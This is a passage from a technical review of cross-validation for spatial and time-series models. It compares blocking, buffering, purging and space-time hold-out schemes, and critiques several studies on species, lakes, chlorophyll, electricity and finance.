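| Scheme | Best setting (radius and buffer as share of map width) | Mean RMSE at that setting | Runs in target range, best setting | Runs in target range, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid blocks | 9 blocks, buffer 24% | 0.738 | 61% | 28% |
| Clusters | 10 clusters, buffer 15% | 0.694 | 60% | 37% |
| Leave-one-disc-out | Radius 21%, buffer 18% | 0.718 | 60% | 32% |
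| Buffered leave-one-out | Buffer 48% | 0.524 | 7% | 1% |
| Random folds | 2 folds | 0.475 | 2% | 2% |

Blocks, clusters and discs did about equally well at their best settings, and all three needed a buffer. Clusters were the least sensitive to the settings, although this may be because the team tried a narrower range of settings for them. Holding out half the map at a time overstated the error. Even the best schemes missed the target range in about 40% of runs, because estimates from a single landscape vary a lot. At the best settings, the standard deviation of the estimates was around 0.1, more than twice that of the true errors.

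The poor result for buffered leave-one-out contradicts Roberts and colleagues, who found that it came close to the true error with a buffer of about 10 cells. In the newer study, its estimate was far too low even with a buffer of 24 cells. Part of the difference may come from how the scores were averaged. Mahoney and colleagues describe cross-validation as computing a score for each test set and then averaging the scores. The RMSE of a single observation is its absolute error, so this average would be the mean absolute error. For normally distributed errors, that is about 20% lower than the RMSE, which would reduce the true value of 0.715 to about 0.57. If the team scored buffered leave-one-out this way, a good part of the shortfall is unrelated to the buffer. It is safer to pool the squared errors from all test points before taking the square root, as in the formula above.

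The two simulations also share some limits. Their samples form a complete, regular grid, which field data seldom do. Both calculate the true error on entirely new landscapes, so they cannot show which scheme best estimates the error of a map of the sampled area. Blocking may overestimate that error.

### The Baltic Sea study

*Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation* (Stock, 2025) used a more realistic sampling pattern, based on 2,728 places and dates at which research ships had measured chlorophyll in the Baltic Sea and a satellite had a clear view. Stock replaced the measurements with synthetic values, a weighted average of a simulation model's output and an existing satellite product. Because these values cover the whole sea, Stock could calculate a trained model's true error everywhere, while the training data kept the uneven coverage of real cruises.

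Stock drew whole cruises at random to make 2,000 smaller datasets. The blocking software could not build the larger blocks for some of the small datasets, which left 1,426 datasets of 200 to 1,500 observations. Stock trained three models on each dataset: a simple regression on the ratio of two colour bands, a random forest on several satellite bands, and a random forest that also had the coordinates. For the automatic blocks, Stock varied the size (from 2 to 300 km), the shape, the number of folds and how blocks were assigned to folds. Stock also tried hand-drawn blocks, including the sea's recognised subbasins.

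Block size mattered most, and the other choices had only small effects. For blocks of at least 200 km, for example, cross-validation understated the percentage error of the forest without coordinates by 24% with squares and 25% with hexagons. Stock suggests large square blocks, ten folds and systematic assignment as reasonable defaults, but holding out whole subbasins was the best strategy overall. The average percentage errors were:

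| Model | True error | Ten random folds | Best automatic blocks | Subbasins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-ratio regression | 40% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Random forest | 49% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| Random forest with coordinates | 54% | 24% | 31% | 37% |

The simple regression was the best model in almost every dataset, and the forest with coordinates was on average the worst. Random folds reversed this ranking and put the forest with coordinates first in more than 99% of datasets. Subbasin blocks did better but still ranked it first in more than half the datasets by percentage error, and in more than 80% by RMSE. With that forest excluded, all the schemes with large blocks identified the better of the other two models more than 98% of the time.

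So even with the best blocks, cross-validation favoured a model that was too complex. One possible reason is that some of the largest true errors were in the Bothnian Bay, which had the fewest data, so cross-validation could rarely test the models there. If samples are this uneven, it would be sensible to drop coordinates from the candidate predictors rather than rely on blocked cross-validation to reject them.

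Large blocks also sometimes overstated the error. The band-ratio regression had an RMSE of 0.18, but holding out subbasins gave an estimate of 0.20. The estimate was higher because parts of the sea are well sampled, and prediction is easier there than in a subbasin left out of training.

The study also found that a variogram can fail to give a usable range. The predictors' variograms were still rising at 500 km, which is too large for a block in the Baltic, so Stock plotted correlograms, which show the correlation between pairs of points against the distance between them. These levelled off at around 200 km for three of the satellite bands and 300 km for the other two, and blocks of about that size worked fairly well. They are smaller than the blocks Roberts and colleagues recommend, perhaps because Stock's models had to predict the same sea they were trained on.

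### Models that read image patches

A buffer based only on autocorrelation can be too narrow for a model that looks at a patch of image around each pixel. The model may then take in training pixels when it makes a prediction for a test pixel. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, give a rule for preventing this. Let a patch extend r pixels in every direction from its centre, so that it is 2r + 1 pixels wide. If d is the distance between two centres, counted as the larger of the row and column differences, the patches have no pixel in common only when

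d ≥ 2r + 1

Patches of 5 by 5 pixels therefore need a separation of five pixels, and patches of 25 by 25 need 25. The team worked with Salinas, a farmland image whose pixels are 3.7 m wide, so these separations are about 19 m and 93 m. The image is only about 800 m across, so the 93 m separation leaves noticeably fewer pixels for training and testing.

Researchers commonly split this image at random, and in a random split made by Faghih and colleagues, nearly half the test pixels touched a training pixel. For comparison, the team cut the labelled pixels of each crop or land-cover class into contiguous chunks with a narrow buffer between them. They kept only pixels whose patch contained no pixels from the buffer or from another part of the split. With 5 by 5 pixel patches, 94% of the test pixels and 68% of the training pixels remained. With 7 by 7 patches, one class had no validation pixels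 left, so the team limited every model to 5 by 5. They had to exclude HyperSIGMA, a large pretrained model that reads 16 pixels in each direction, because no training patch of that size would fit.

The ten models' average F1 score, taken over all classes, fell from 0.926 with the random split to 0.779 with the separated one, using equally large training sets. The ranking also changed, and SpectralFormer dropped from third to eighth. The five models that read single pixels lost 0.12 on average, and the five that read patches lost 0.17. Single-pixel inputs cannot overlap, so most of the drop probably comes from the similarity of nearby pixels and a smaller part from overlapping patches, though the models also differ in other ways.

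The team calls its split leakage-free, but the split only prevents training and test patches from sharing pixels. Some training and test pixels are two pixels apart, and two chunks of the same class may well belong to the same field. The separated score might therefore still overestimate performance on a new field. A modeller who wants to deal with both shared pixels and autocorrelation should make the buffer at least as wide as the larger of 2r + 1 pixels and the autocorrelation range. Keeping even the edges of the patches a full range apart would require a buffer of about 2r pixels plus the range.

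### Lost environments and blocks in predictor space

Climate and terrain vary gradually, so a large block can contain all the data for some kind of environment. Suppose the 200 km region gets warmer from north to south, with annual means from 5 to 15 °C. Holding out the northernmost quarter removes every place colder than 7.5 °C from training. The model then has to extrapolate in temperature, and its test error will partly reflect this extra difficulty, even if people will only use the model to fill gaps within the region. Holding out one 50 km square in the north would leave three similar squares in the training set, though a buffer would remove part of one or two of them.

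When the aim is interpolation, Roberts and colleagues suggest limiting the problem by making the blocks no larger than necessary, keeping as much data as possible for training, and spreading the environments evenly over the folds. If the model will have to predict for unfamiliar conditions, such as a warmer climate, the modeller can cut blocks in predictor space, grouping observations with similar temperature, rainfall and so on, wherever they are on the map.

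blockCV does this by k-means clustering on the scaled predictors. It can also mix in geographic distance, using

d² = (1 − w) × d²(environment) + w × d²(location)

With w = 0 the clusters depend only on the environment, and with w = 1 only on location. Values in between favour, but do not guarantee, clusters that are compact on the map.

Purely environmental blocks can leave training and test points side by side. A cold ridge and the warm valley below it may be in different folds but only 2 km apart, and they may share soils, diseases and history. Roberts and colleagues compared the approaches on records of Douglas fir in western North America. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random site with the tree above a random site without it. Environmental blocks reduced AUC moderately, and large spatial blocks reduced it much more. Buffered leave-one-out required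 the least extrapolation and gave the highest AUC of the spatial schemes at a similar distance.

The residuals in that study were autocorrelated up to about 220 km, but AUC kept falling well beyond this distance. Roberts and colleagues doubt that new environments explain the decline, because blocking by environment had a moderate effect. They think it more likely that competition, disease and local adaptation differ between distant regions, and that the model had learned local patterns that did not hold elsewhere. If so, a buffer equal to the range of residual autocorrelation would have been too narrow to test how well the model predicts in a new region.

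If the concern is warming, the environmental fold with the hottest sites is the relevant test, and the fold with the coldest sites provides little evidence about the effect of warming. Roberts and colleagues suggest that in such cases results for particular folds may be more informative than the overall average.

### Checking the folds

It helps to count the observations in every fold before training any models, and the number in each class if the response is categorical. A rare species may be absent from whole blocks, and AUC is undefined for a test set without presences. By default, blockCV tries 100 random assignments of blocks to folds and keeps the one with the most even counts. For a continuous response, it first sorts the values into four groups of roughly equal size. Its newest version can also balance folds made from clusters or from existing groups, such as survey sites, without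 splitting a group.

The next check is whether the training data cover the range of predictor values in each test fold. The blockCV package can compute a similarity score that is negative for any test point where at least one predictor lies outside its training range. If a third of the test points in a fold have negative scores, the fold mostly tests extrapolation, and smaller blocks or a different assignment of blocks to folds may be better if the model is meant to fill gaps. The score does not detect new combinations of familiar values. A cold, dry site gets a positive score if the training data include cold, wet sites and warm, dry ones, so it helps to also check distances across all predictors together.

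Finally, after applying the buffer, the modeller should list the distance from each test point to its nearest training point. If the shortest distance is a few hundred metres when the range is 20 km, there is an error in the folds or the units. blockCV reports these distances for each fold, but its function for cutting grid blocks has no buffer option. spatialsample, the R package that Mahoney and colleagues built for their comparison, can add a buffer to blocks, clusters or single points.

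## Splitting by time, and by place and time together

A modeller who splits a series by time must decide whether the model may train on data from after the test period, a choice that doesn't arise when splitting by place. If the process stays the same over time, later data do little harm as long as a suitable gap separates them from the test period, and using them lets the modeller test on every period while still training on most of the data. If the process changes, a model trained on later data has already learned from the new conditions, even with a gap.

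### The main schemes

Suppose a modeller has data from 2011 to 2020. In the simplest scheme, last-block hold-out, they train on the early years (say 2011–2018) and test on the rest. This requires fitting only one model, but the result depends on whatever happened in 2019 and 2020.

With an expanding window, the modeller trains on 2011–2015 and tests on 2016, then trains on 2011–2016 and tests on 2017, and so on up to 2020. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation, and people in finance call it walk-forward testing. A rolling window works the same way but drops the oldest year each time, so every model trains on five years. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe rolling windows as the usual choice when old data are out of date. They also describe repeated hold-out, which picks several cut-off dates at random and, for each, trains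 on a period before it and tests on a period after it.

Blocked k-fold cuts the series into contiguous blocks and holds out each in turn, training on all the others. Racine's hv-block method (2000) extends h-block cross-validation by testing on short blocks instead of single observations, and still leaves h observations on either side out of the training data.

Purged k-fold with embargo comes from finance, where a label often summarises a future period, such as the return over the next month. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, traces it to a 2018 book by López de Prado. Purging removes training rows whose labels overlap the test period. The embargo also removes training rows from just after the test block, because their predictors would still reflect the test period.

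The combinatorial version holds out several blocks at a time, in every possible combination. With six blocks held out two at a time, there are 15 splits, and each block is tested in five of them. The modeller can assemble these predictions into five complete test series and see how much the result varies. The five series are far from independent, because they all come from the same ten years.

| Scheme | Trains on | Tests on | Later data in training? |
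|---|---|---|---|
| Last-block hold-out | 2011–2018 | 2019–2020 | No |
| Expanding window | Every year before the test year | 2016 to 2020, one at a time | No |
| Rolling window | The five years before the test year | 2016 to 2020, one at a time | No |
| Blocked k-fold | All other blocks | Each block in turn | Yes |
| h-block | Everything more than h steps from the test observation | Each observation in turn | Yes |
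| hv-block | Everything more than h steps from the test block | A short block around each observation | Yes |
| Purged k-fold with embargo | All other blocks, minus overlapping labels and a gap after the test block | Each block in turn | Yes |
| Combinatorial purged | The remaining blocks, with the same removals | Every combination of two or more blocks | Yes |

Cerqueira and colleagues include another variant that keeps random folds but removes every training observation within a set range of a test observation. They warn that it may leave too little data to fit a model. With 1,000 observations, five folds and a range of ten steps, a training observation is kept only if none of the 20 observations within ten steps of it is in the test fold. The chance of that is about 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, so about nine of the 800 training observations would remain.

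Keeping the data in order also has a practical advantage. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, Christoph Bergmeir notes that many forecasting methods process a series one value at a time and have trouble when values are missing from the middle.

### When later data matter

Suppose the concept shift in the antelope example, where farmers fence off the river, happens in 2015. An expanding window that tests on 2015 trains the model only on unfenced years, so the model's error will be large. Blocked k-fold might hold out 2015 and 2016 and train on all the other years, including four fenced ones, or three if 2017 is left out as a gap. The k-fold error therefore shows how well the model can predict fenced years after training on other fenced years, which somebody forecasting in 2014 would not have had.

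Training on data from after the test period is appropriate if the real task includes such data. For example, a team estimating a missing 2013 count will already have the 2014 count, so removing it from training would make the test harder than the real task. Later data also do little harm if the process is stable and they are far enough from the test block.

Li proves how much a modeller gives up by refusing later data. Let α be the smallest share of the series that any of the models trains on, and β the share that is in a test set at some point. Let Λ be the largest share of the series that any model trains on from after the start of its test set. Then

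α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

The argument is simplest when Λ = 0. Every test observation lies at or after the earliest one, so β is at most the share of the series from that point onwards. The model tested on that earliest observation can train only on what came before it, so α is at most the remaining share, and α + β cannot exceed 1. If the modeller tests on the last five of the ten years, the first model can train on at most five. The expanding window reaches this limit exactly. Five-fold blocking has α = 0.8 and β = 1, so Λ must be at least 0.8, and the model tested on the first block does train entirely on later data.

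Li's second result is that the harm from later training data depends on how close they are to the test data, not on how much there is. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the nearest later training observation is δ steps from a test observation, the resulting bias is at most 2M × β_mix(δ), where β_mix is a standard measure of the dependence between the past of a series and its future δ steps on. This bound covers only dependence. Li states that under drift it still holds but loses its meaning, because the model has trained on conditions that a real forecaster would not yet have met.

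An experiment on pure noise illustrates the point about distance. Li generated 3,000 independent random returns and tried to predict the sum of the next 20 from four moving averages of past returns. The model was a one-nearest-neighbour regression, which copies the label of the training row with the most similar predictors. Past returns contain no information about future ones in these data, so the correlation between predictions and outcomes should be zero.

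| Scheme | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five random folds | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five contiguous blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five blocks, purged by 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding window, 20-step gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% held out, 20-step gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

With random folds, the training row most similar to a test row is usually one or two steps away in time, and their labels share 18 or 19 of their 20 returns. Contiguous blocks use just as much data from after the test period but nearly eliminate this overlap. Purging made almost no difference, because the blocks were 600 steps long and only about 5% of rows were within 20 steps of a boundary. With 40-step blocks, almost every row would have been that close, and purging would have mattered a great deal.

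Keeping the data in order means the test covers less of the record, so it may miss whole types of conditions. Li points out that strategies tuned on a rising market can fail in a falling one. The models also train on less data than the final one will (five to nine years in the ten-year example, or seven on average), so their error will usually be somewhat higher than the final model's. This may favour simple models, since complex ones tend to gain more from extra data.

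Li suggests reporting each test block's error against the size of its training set instead of a single average. With an expanding window, these errors are hard to interpret because later blocks have both more training data and different conditions. Running a rolling window alongside helps, since its training sets are all the same size.

### Setting the gap

The gap depends on three things: how far ahead the label extends, how far back the predictors extend, and how long the series itself remembers. Suppose a utility forecasts average electricity demand over the next 24 hours, using the past 168 hours of demand and temperature. The row for hour t then draws on

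- predictors from hours t − 167 to t
- a label from hours t + 1 to t + 24

so each row uses 192 hours of raw data. Let s be the first test row.

To stop the labels overlapping, the last training label has to end before the first test label begins. This requires t + 24 < s + 1, so the last permitted training row is s − 24. To make sure that no hour of raw data contributes to both a training row and a test row, the training label must also end before the first test row's predictors begin. That requires t + 24 < s − 167, so the last permitted row is s − 192. With a label horizon H and a lookback of L steps, counting the current one, the general rules are:

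| Aim | Distance between training and test rows | Hourly example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the labels | H | 24 hours |
| Separate all raw data | H + L | 192 hours |

A 24-hour gap before the test block is normally right for a forecasting test. A utility that retrains its model every day has complete labels up to 24 hours ago, and its predictors properly include hours that were part of recent training labels. A 192-hour gap would withhold a week of training rows that the utility will have in practice. If the utility retrains only once a month, a month-long test block reproduces the ageing of the model without any extra gap.

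A gap of 192 hours is safer after the test block, though it matters only for schemes that train on later data. A training row 100 hours after the last test row has a separate label, but its predictors include the demand that the model is meant to predict for the test row. The modeller would therefore purge 24 hours on both sides of the block and add an embargo of 168 hours after it. This removes only a small share of the training rows if the record is long. With a year of hourly data in five blocks, the gaps around an interior test block would remove 214 of the 7,008 training rows, or 3%.

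Separate windows can still be alike. In a three-week heatwave, demand will be high both before and after a 192-hour gap. Li recommends a gap of H + cτ, where τ describes how quickly autocorrelation fades and c is between two and three. With τ = 48 hours, the gap would be 120 to 168 hours. However, Li uses τ for two different quantities. After 3τ, correlation falls to 5% if τ is the scale of an exponential decay, but only to 12.5% if it is a half-life, as in Li's practical advice. To keep the raw data windows themselves cτ apart, a modeller would need a gap of H + L + cτ, or 288 to 336 hours here.

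Published gaps do not always follow from these rules. *MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic time series, uses hourly data with label horizons and lags of up to 168 hours. It leaves 168 hours between the training, validation and final test periods, so the two gaps take up 336 of the 10,000 hours in the smaller version of each dataset. Each gap is long enough to keep the predictors of test rows out of the training hours. If training rows near a gap could take their labels from it, full separation would need 336 hours per gap.

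Karpman, Basu and Easley (2022), in *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data*, use half-hour bars of trading to predict whether measures such as a firm's volatility will rise. Their lookback and horizon are each 50 bars, slightly more than four trading days, and they purge five days (60 bars) on either side of the test block. The purge is longer than the horizon but shorter than the 100 bars that each row spans, so the nearest training rows still share up to 39 bars of trading with test rows. This overlap may well have had little effect on their results, but a ten-day purge would have removed it.

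### When ordinary k-fold is valid for a series

Random folds are not always wrong for time series. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that ordinary k-fold is valid under two conditions:

- The model is purely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a value only from earlier values of the same series.
- Its errors are uncorrelated.

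The simplest case is yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where the model has to estimate φ and the errors εₜ are independent of each other. Suppose the modeller holds out the row that predicts yₜ from yₜ₋₁. The next row, which predicts yₜ₊₁ from yₜ, stays in the training set, so the training data still contain the held-out value as a predictor. Despite this apparent leak, the error in predicting yₜ still includes all of εₜ, because the regression uses the next row only to estimate φ, and that row's error, εₜ₊₁, is independent of εₜ.

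If the true process also depends on yₜ₋₂ and the model leaves it out, the errors of neighbouring rows are correlated and the argument fails. Bergmeir and colleagues say their condition holds, for example, when a model contains a more suitable one, such as a regression on five past values when two would be enough. The implication, as stated in *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a Stata package for regression, is that k-fold can be used for autoregressive models that overfit but are otherwise well specified. An analyst could thus use k-fold to choose how many past values to include, as long as the candidate models include enough of them.

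In *CVar*, Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that runs k-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model, with either random or blocked folds. The function also applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation among the residuals, over 24 lags by default. Checking the residuals this way is sensible, but they are a poor guide when a model has outside predictors that drift along with the response.

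The electricity forecast meets neither condition. It uses temperature, and its labels overlap, since two that are an hour apart share 23 of their 24 hours. Their errors will be strongly correlated even if the errors of a one-hour forecast are independent. Li's noise experiment fails for the same reason. Li's advice never to use random folds on data with serial dependence or overlapping labels is therefore too strict about serial dependence, and the autoregressive result is a valid special case in Li's own theory.

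*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, disputes even this special case. It argues that cross-validation generally remains biased for vector autoregressions, which predict several series from their joint past, and for models whose errors are unpredictable from the past. The two results are compatible if the bias shrinks as the series gets longer. An analyst who uses random folds on a short series should at least compare the result with one from an expanding window.

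### Comparisons on real data

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation stay the same over time. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, most of the evidence in favour of k-fold came from such series. They cite Bergmeir and colleagues, who ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of three artificial processes, with 200 values per series. K-fold estimated the error more accurately than a single hold-out, provided the model was correctly specified.

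Cerqueira and colleagues have two objections to this kind of comparison. K-fold averages several estimates while the hold-out gives only one, so some of k-fold's advantage comes from averaging. Real series also tend to change in ways that artificial ones do not. The researchers compared the schemes on three stationary synthetic processes and 62 real series from various fields, using models that predicted the next value from past ones. Cross-validation worked on the stationary series. On the real series, which may drift in several ways at once, schemes that keep training data before test data gave the most accurate estimates.

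The models in that comparison were autoregressive, so the result is better evidence about drift than about near-copies of test rows. It suggests that meeting the condition on the errors is not enough if the process changes.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tried to measure the effect of time order by itself. An expanding window trains on less data than five-fold cross-validation, so comparing the two would mix the effect of time order with that of training set size. Roth therefore added a control that shuffles the rows and then uses the same expanding fold sizes. The difference in AUC between this control and the properly ordered test can't come from training set size.

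| Datasets | Number | Mean AUC difference | Share with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency pairs | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Columns that only look like dates | 23 | +0.002 | Not reported |

Roth included the currency pairs as a check, reasoning that prices in an efficient market have no structure in time to exploit. The difference for these pairs was near zero, which suggests that the method does not create one by itself.

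The figure of 0.023 is less reliable. Only eight of the 14 datasets had a positive difference, close to the seven expected by chance. The largest difference came from credit card fraud, at 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full 284,000. If the average includes the larger figure, replacing it with the smaller one would reduce the average to about 0.015. Electricity prices and a drug directory each showed about 0.03, and road safety 0.02. Shuffling also both places training rows right next to test rows and adds data from later conditions. The experiment cannot show which of these inflates the score, or whether a gap between training and test rows would have been enough to prevent it.

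### Preprocessing that uses later data

Splitting the rows correctly does not prevent leakage if the values in a row depend on later data. Suppose the utility's meter fails at 14:00 and an analyst fills in the missing reading with the average of those at 13:00 and 15:00. A model that forecasts 15:00 demand at 14:00 can then recover the 15:00 reading exactly, by doubling the filled value and subtracting the 13:00 reading. Even a very wide gap between training and test rows would not prevent this, because the leak is within the test row. Varshavskiy and colleagues interpolate missing stretches of up to six hours before splitting their series, so some of their test rows could contain information about their own labels despite the 168-hour embargo.

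In *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, Hossain and Gani (2026) measured the effect of such steps on 1,000 meltwater lakes in Greenland. Each lake ended the 2019 season in one of four ways: it drained quickly, drained slowly, froze over, or disappeared under snow. They cut off the satellite and temperature records at 14 dates between 1 May and 31 December, trained a separate classifier for each date, and recorded how early the classifiers could identify each outcome. The result would be meaningless if August data had affected the July values.

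They found three common steps that let this happen, and replaced each with one that uses only earlier days:

| Usual step | How later data get in | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolating across cloudy days | The filled value depends on the next clear day | Carry the last observation forward |
| Smoothing with a centred 12-day window | The average includes the following six days | Average the latest 12 days |
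| Scaling by whole-season statistics | The mean and spread depend on the rest of the season | Use the mean and spread up to that day |

They also changed the filter that removes outliers, which normally compares each value with its neighbours on both sides.

Smoothing is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a lake is full up to 10 July and empty from 11 July. A centred window for 8 July runs from 2 to 14 July and contains nine full days and four empty ones, so its average is 0.69. The smoothed record therefore begins to fall several days before the lake drains. With the trailing window, the value for 8 July is still 1, but the record responds to a sudden change about six days late.

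The leak was small here. The usual steps raised macro-recall (the share of lakes correctly identified, averaged over the four outcomes) by at most 1.3 percentage points, and in mid-May they lowered it by 3.4 points with random folds. The date at which each outcome became identifiable did not change. One reason may be that smoothing reaches only six days past the cut-off, while the dates are about two weeks apart. Roth found similarly little harm from fitting scalers and encoders to all the data, which raised AUC by less than 0.005 under random folds.

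The effect may not always be this small, as the meter example shows. A simple check is to delete all data after some date, run the preprocessing again, and compare the values up to that date with the original ones. Any value that changes depends on later data.

### Holding out places and periods together

Many datasets record several places over several periods. Leave-location-out holds out only places and leave-time-out holds out only periods, so a model that will predict new places in new periods needs a test that holds out both at once.

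Suppose there are four regions and four years of data, and the test cell is region D in 2019:

| Region | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Train | Train | Discard | Later |
| B | Train | Train | Discard | Later |
| C | Train | Train | Discard | Later |
| D | Discard | Discard | **Test** | Discard |

The modeller discards the other years of region D because its soils, management and survey methods may persist from year to year, and discards the other regions in 2019 because they may have had the same drought. The modeller trains on the three cells marked "Later" if the aim is to fill in missing records, but discards them if the aim is to forecast.

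With P groups of places and Q periods, if training can include data from after the test period, each model trains on a share (1 − 1/P)(1 − 1/Q) of the data. For five of each, that is 64%. The test cell makes up 4%, and the modeller discards the other 32%. Testing every cell takes 25 models. Testing forecasts for the final period alone takes five, each with the same training share, but doesn't show how much the error varies between periods.

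The easiest way to find out which of these removals matters is to keep the test cell fixed and change the training data. The modeller can train once without region D, once without 2019, and once without either, randomly cutting the larger training sets to the size of the smallest, much as Roth's control does. If removing 2019 from the other regions raises the error sharply, the model has been relying on conditions that all the regions shared that year.

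The same distinction applies to buffers. A modeller could remove training rows that are near the test row in both place and time, or rows that are near it in either one. Suppose there are 100 sites with 120 monthly records each, and a test row has ten sites (including its own) within the spatial range and 13 months within the temporal range. The first rule removes 130 of the 12,000 rows, while the second removes 2,370, or about 20%. The first rule is enough to keep near-copies of the test row out of training, but it leaves in the test site's own earlier and later records, so it doesn't test whether the model generalises to a new place.

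Cutting the data into space-time boxes has a similar weakness if the boxes are assigned to folds at random. Pregowska and Kalaji (2026), in *Implicit neural representations as a coordinate-based framework for continuous environmental field reconstruction*, divide records of flowering plants into boxes of 5° by 5° and 30 days, and put about 80% of the boxes in the training set. An interior box shares a face with six others, so the chance that none of the six is in training is about 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. Nearly every test box therefore has training data from the same place in an adjacent 30-day period or from a neighbouring place in the same period. The boxes are also defined by day of the year, regardless of the year, so they test interpolation within the seasonal cycle rather than prediction for a new year.

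For the Greenland lakes, Hossain and Gani held out each of six drainage basins in turn. Compared with random folds, macro-recall fell from 52.4% to 44.5% for the 1 May cut-off and from 73.8% to 68.8% for 15 July, but by the end of the year the difference was only 1.3 points. On 15 July, macro-recall ranged from 56.1% in the northwest to 73.5% in the southwest, a variation that an average over basins does not show.

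The 2018 season was a harder test. Its labels came from another classifier, not experts, so Hossain and Gani first tested on 2019 lakes with the same kind of label. Averaged over the 14 dates, the score fell 10.2 points with the change of labels and a further 8.4 with the change of season. For 15 July, the score on the 2018 lakes was 47.4%. The season test did not hold out basins, and the basin test stayed within one season, so the error for a new basin in a new year is still unknown. Adding the basin and season losses would only be a guess, since a model might fail in both cases for the same reason.

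### A benchmark with species records

*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, by Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev, compares joint space-time folds with other schemes on real data. The researchers modelled where the field gentian, a small flowering plant, grows in Norway and Sweden, using 26 climate, soil and elevation variables. They trained on records from 2003 to 2018 and tested on records from 1994 to 2002. They put the test period first because recent years have more records, but this means that every model was tested on years before its training data.

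Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev tried four kinds of tree-based model, with 120 settings each, and eight schemes for making folds. The spatial blocks were 200, 422 or 600 km wide; 422 km was the estimated autocorrelation range. The joint folds combined the same blocks with four periods of four years. For each scheme, they compared the cross-validated AUC of every setting with its AUC on the 1994–2002 records, both for models retrained on all the 2003–2018 data and for the model fitted in the last fold.

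| Folds | Mean AUC difference, retrained | Rank correlation, retrained | Mean AUC difference, last fold | Rank correlation, last fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.104 | −0.056 | 0.112 | −0.014 |
| Spatial, 200 km | 0.069 | −0.001 | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| Spatial, 422 km | 0.017 | 0.474 | 0.029 | 0.485 |
| Spatial, 600 km | 0.033 | −0.318 | 0.038 | −0.333 |
| Environmental | 0.015 | 0.377 | 0.014 | 0.414 |
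| Joint, 200 km | 0.016 | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.270 |
| Joint, 422 km | 0.027 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.238 |
| Joint, 600 km | 0.042 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.381 |

All the blocked schemes came closer to the test AUC than random folds did. The joint folds came about as close as the purely spatial ones, but with retrained models they were almost useless for ranking the settings. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev suggest that the climate varied too little between the four periods for the extra split to help.

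The rank correlations are averages over four models whose results differed widely. With retraining, random folds had a rank correlation of 0.884 for gradient boosting, the highest of any scheme, and −0.686 for LightGBM, a faster variant of the same method. An average near zero therefore does not mean that random folds ranked every model's settings at random. The differences between schemes also come from one species and one test period, so it seems unwise to read much into them.

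Retrained models had the smaller AUC difference in six of the eight schemes, while last-fold models had the higher rank correlation in seven. These results do not support Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev's claim that last-fold models, which they prefer, have lower errors. For joint folds, keeping the last-fold model also reduced the average test AUC from 0.740 to about 0.70, probably because it was trained on much less data. Retraining on all the data is the better default for a model that people will use.

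The most serious problem is that the test records come from the same two countries as the training records. They test an earlier period in a familiar region, whereas spatial blocks test unfamiliar places. The close match for 422 km blocks could therefore be a coincidence, if changing place happened to reduce performance about as much as changing period. It is also unclear whether the joint folds ever held out a whole period, because the spatial folds are described as running separately within each four-year interval. A fairer test of joint hold-out would need records from a new region in a new period.

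## How the size of the gap changes the measured error

A single blocked split measures error only at the distances its blocks put between test and training data. Repeating the test with wider gaps gives a curve of error against gap size, which shows how far from its training data a model stays useful. The error usually rises with the gap, but the rise can have several causes. A wider gap removes the nearest observations, shrinks the training set, and may leave only data from places or periods where the predictors relate differently to the outcome. The shape of the curve gives some evidence about which cause matters most, and a few extra training runs give better evidence.

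### Drawing the curve

Brenning, in *Spatial machine-learning model diagnostics*, calls such a curve a spatial prediction error profile. The method is buffered leave-one-out with many radii instead of one:

1. Choose a test observation and a radius r, and predict the observation from a model trained only on data farther than r away.
2. Record the error, along with the actual distance d to the nearest remaining training observation.
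3. Repeat for many observations and radii.
4. Sort the errors into bins by d, compute the RMSE in each bin, and plot it against the bin's median distance.

The plot uses d, the distance from the test point to the nearest remaining training sample, because it can be larger than the exclusion radius r. For example, if r is 100 m but the nearest remaining sample is 180 m away, the test measures the model's error at 180 m.

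Brenning drew radii at random and ran the loop 50,000 times on 155 soil samples. Fewer runs would be enough for most models, because the training set changes only when the circle grows past another sample. Each test sample has at most 154 different training sets, so there are at most 23,870 cases. With a large dataset, a few hundred test points and 10 to 20 radii should give a usable curve.

Using the same test points at every distance helps, because only samples with a close neighbour can contribute at very short distances, and these may all come from one intensively surveyed area where prediction is unusually easy or hard. Calculating the errors also uses the same observations many times, so the standard formulas for confidence intervals don't apply.

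### The Meuse floodplain

The 155 samples come from an area about 4 km long and 1 km wide on the Meuse floodplain in the Netherlands, where floods have left sediment contaminated with zinc. The models predict the logarithm of the zinc concentration, and those with predictors use elevation, distance to the river and the two coordinates. The residuals of a linear regression on these variables are autocorrelated up to 926 m, but places on the floodplain are on average only 96 m from the nearest sample. A 926 m buffer would therefore test the model almost ten times farther from its data than mapping the floodplain requires on average.

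Brenning compared seven methods, including these five:

| Method | What it predicts from | How its error changes with distance |
|---|---|---|
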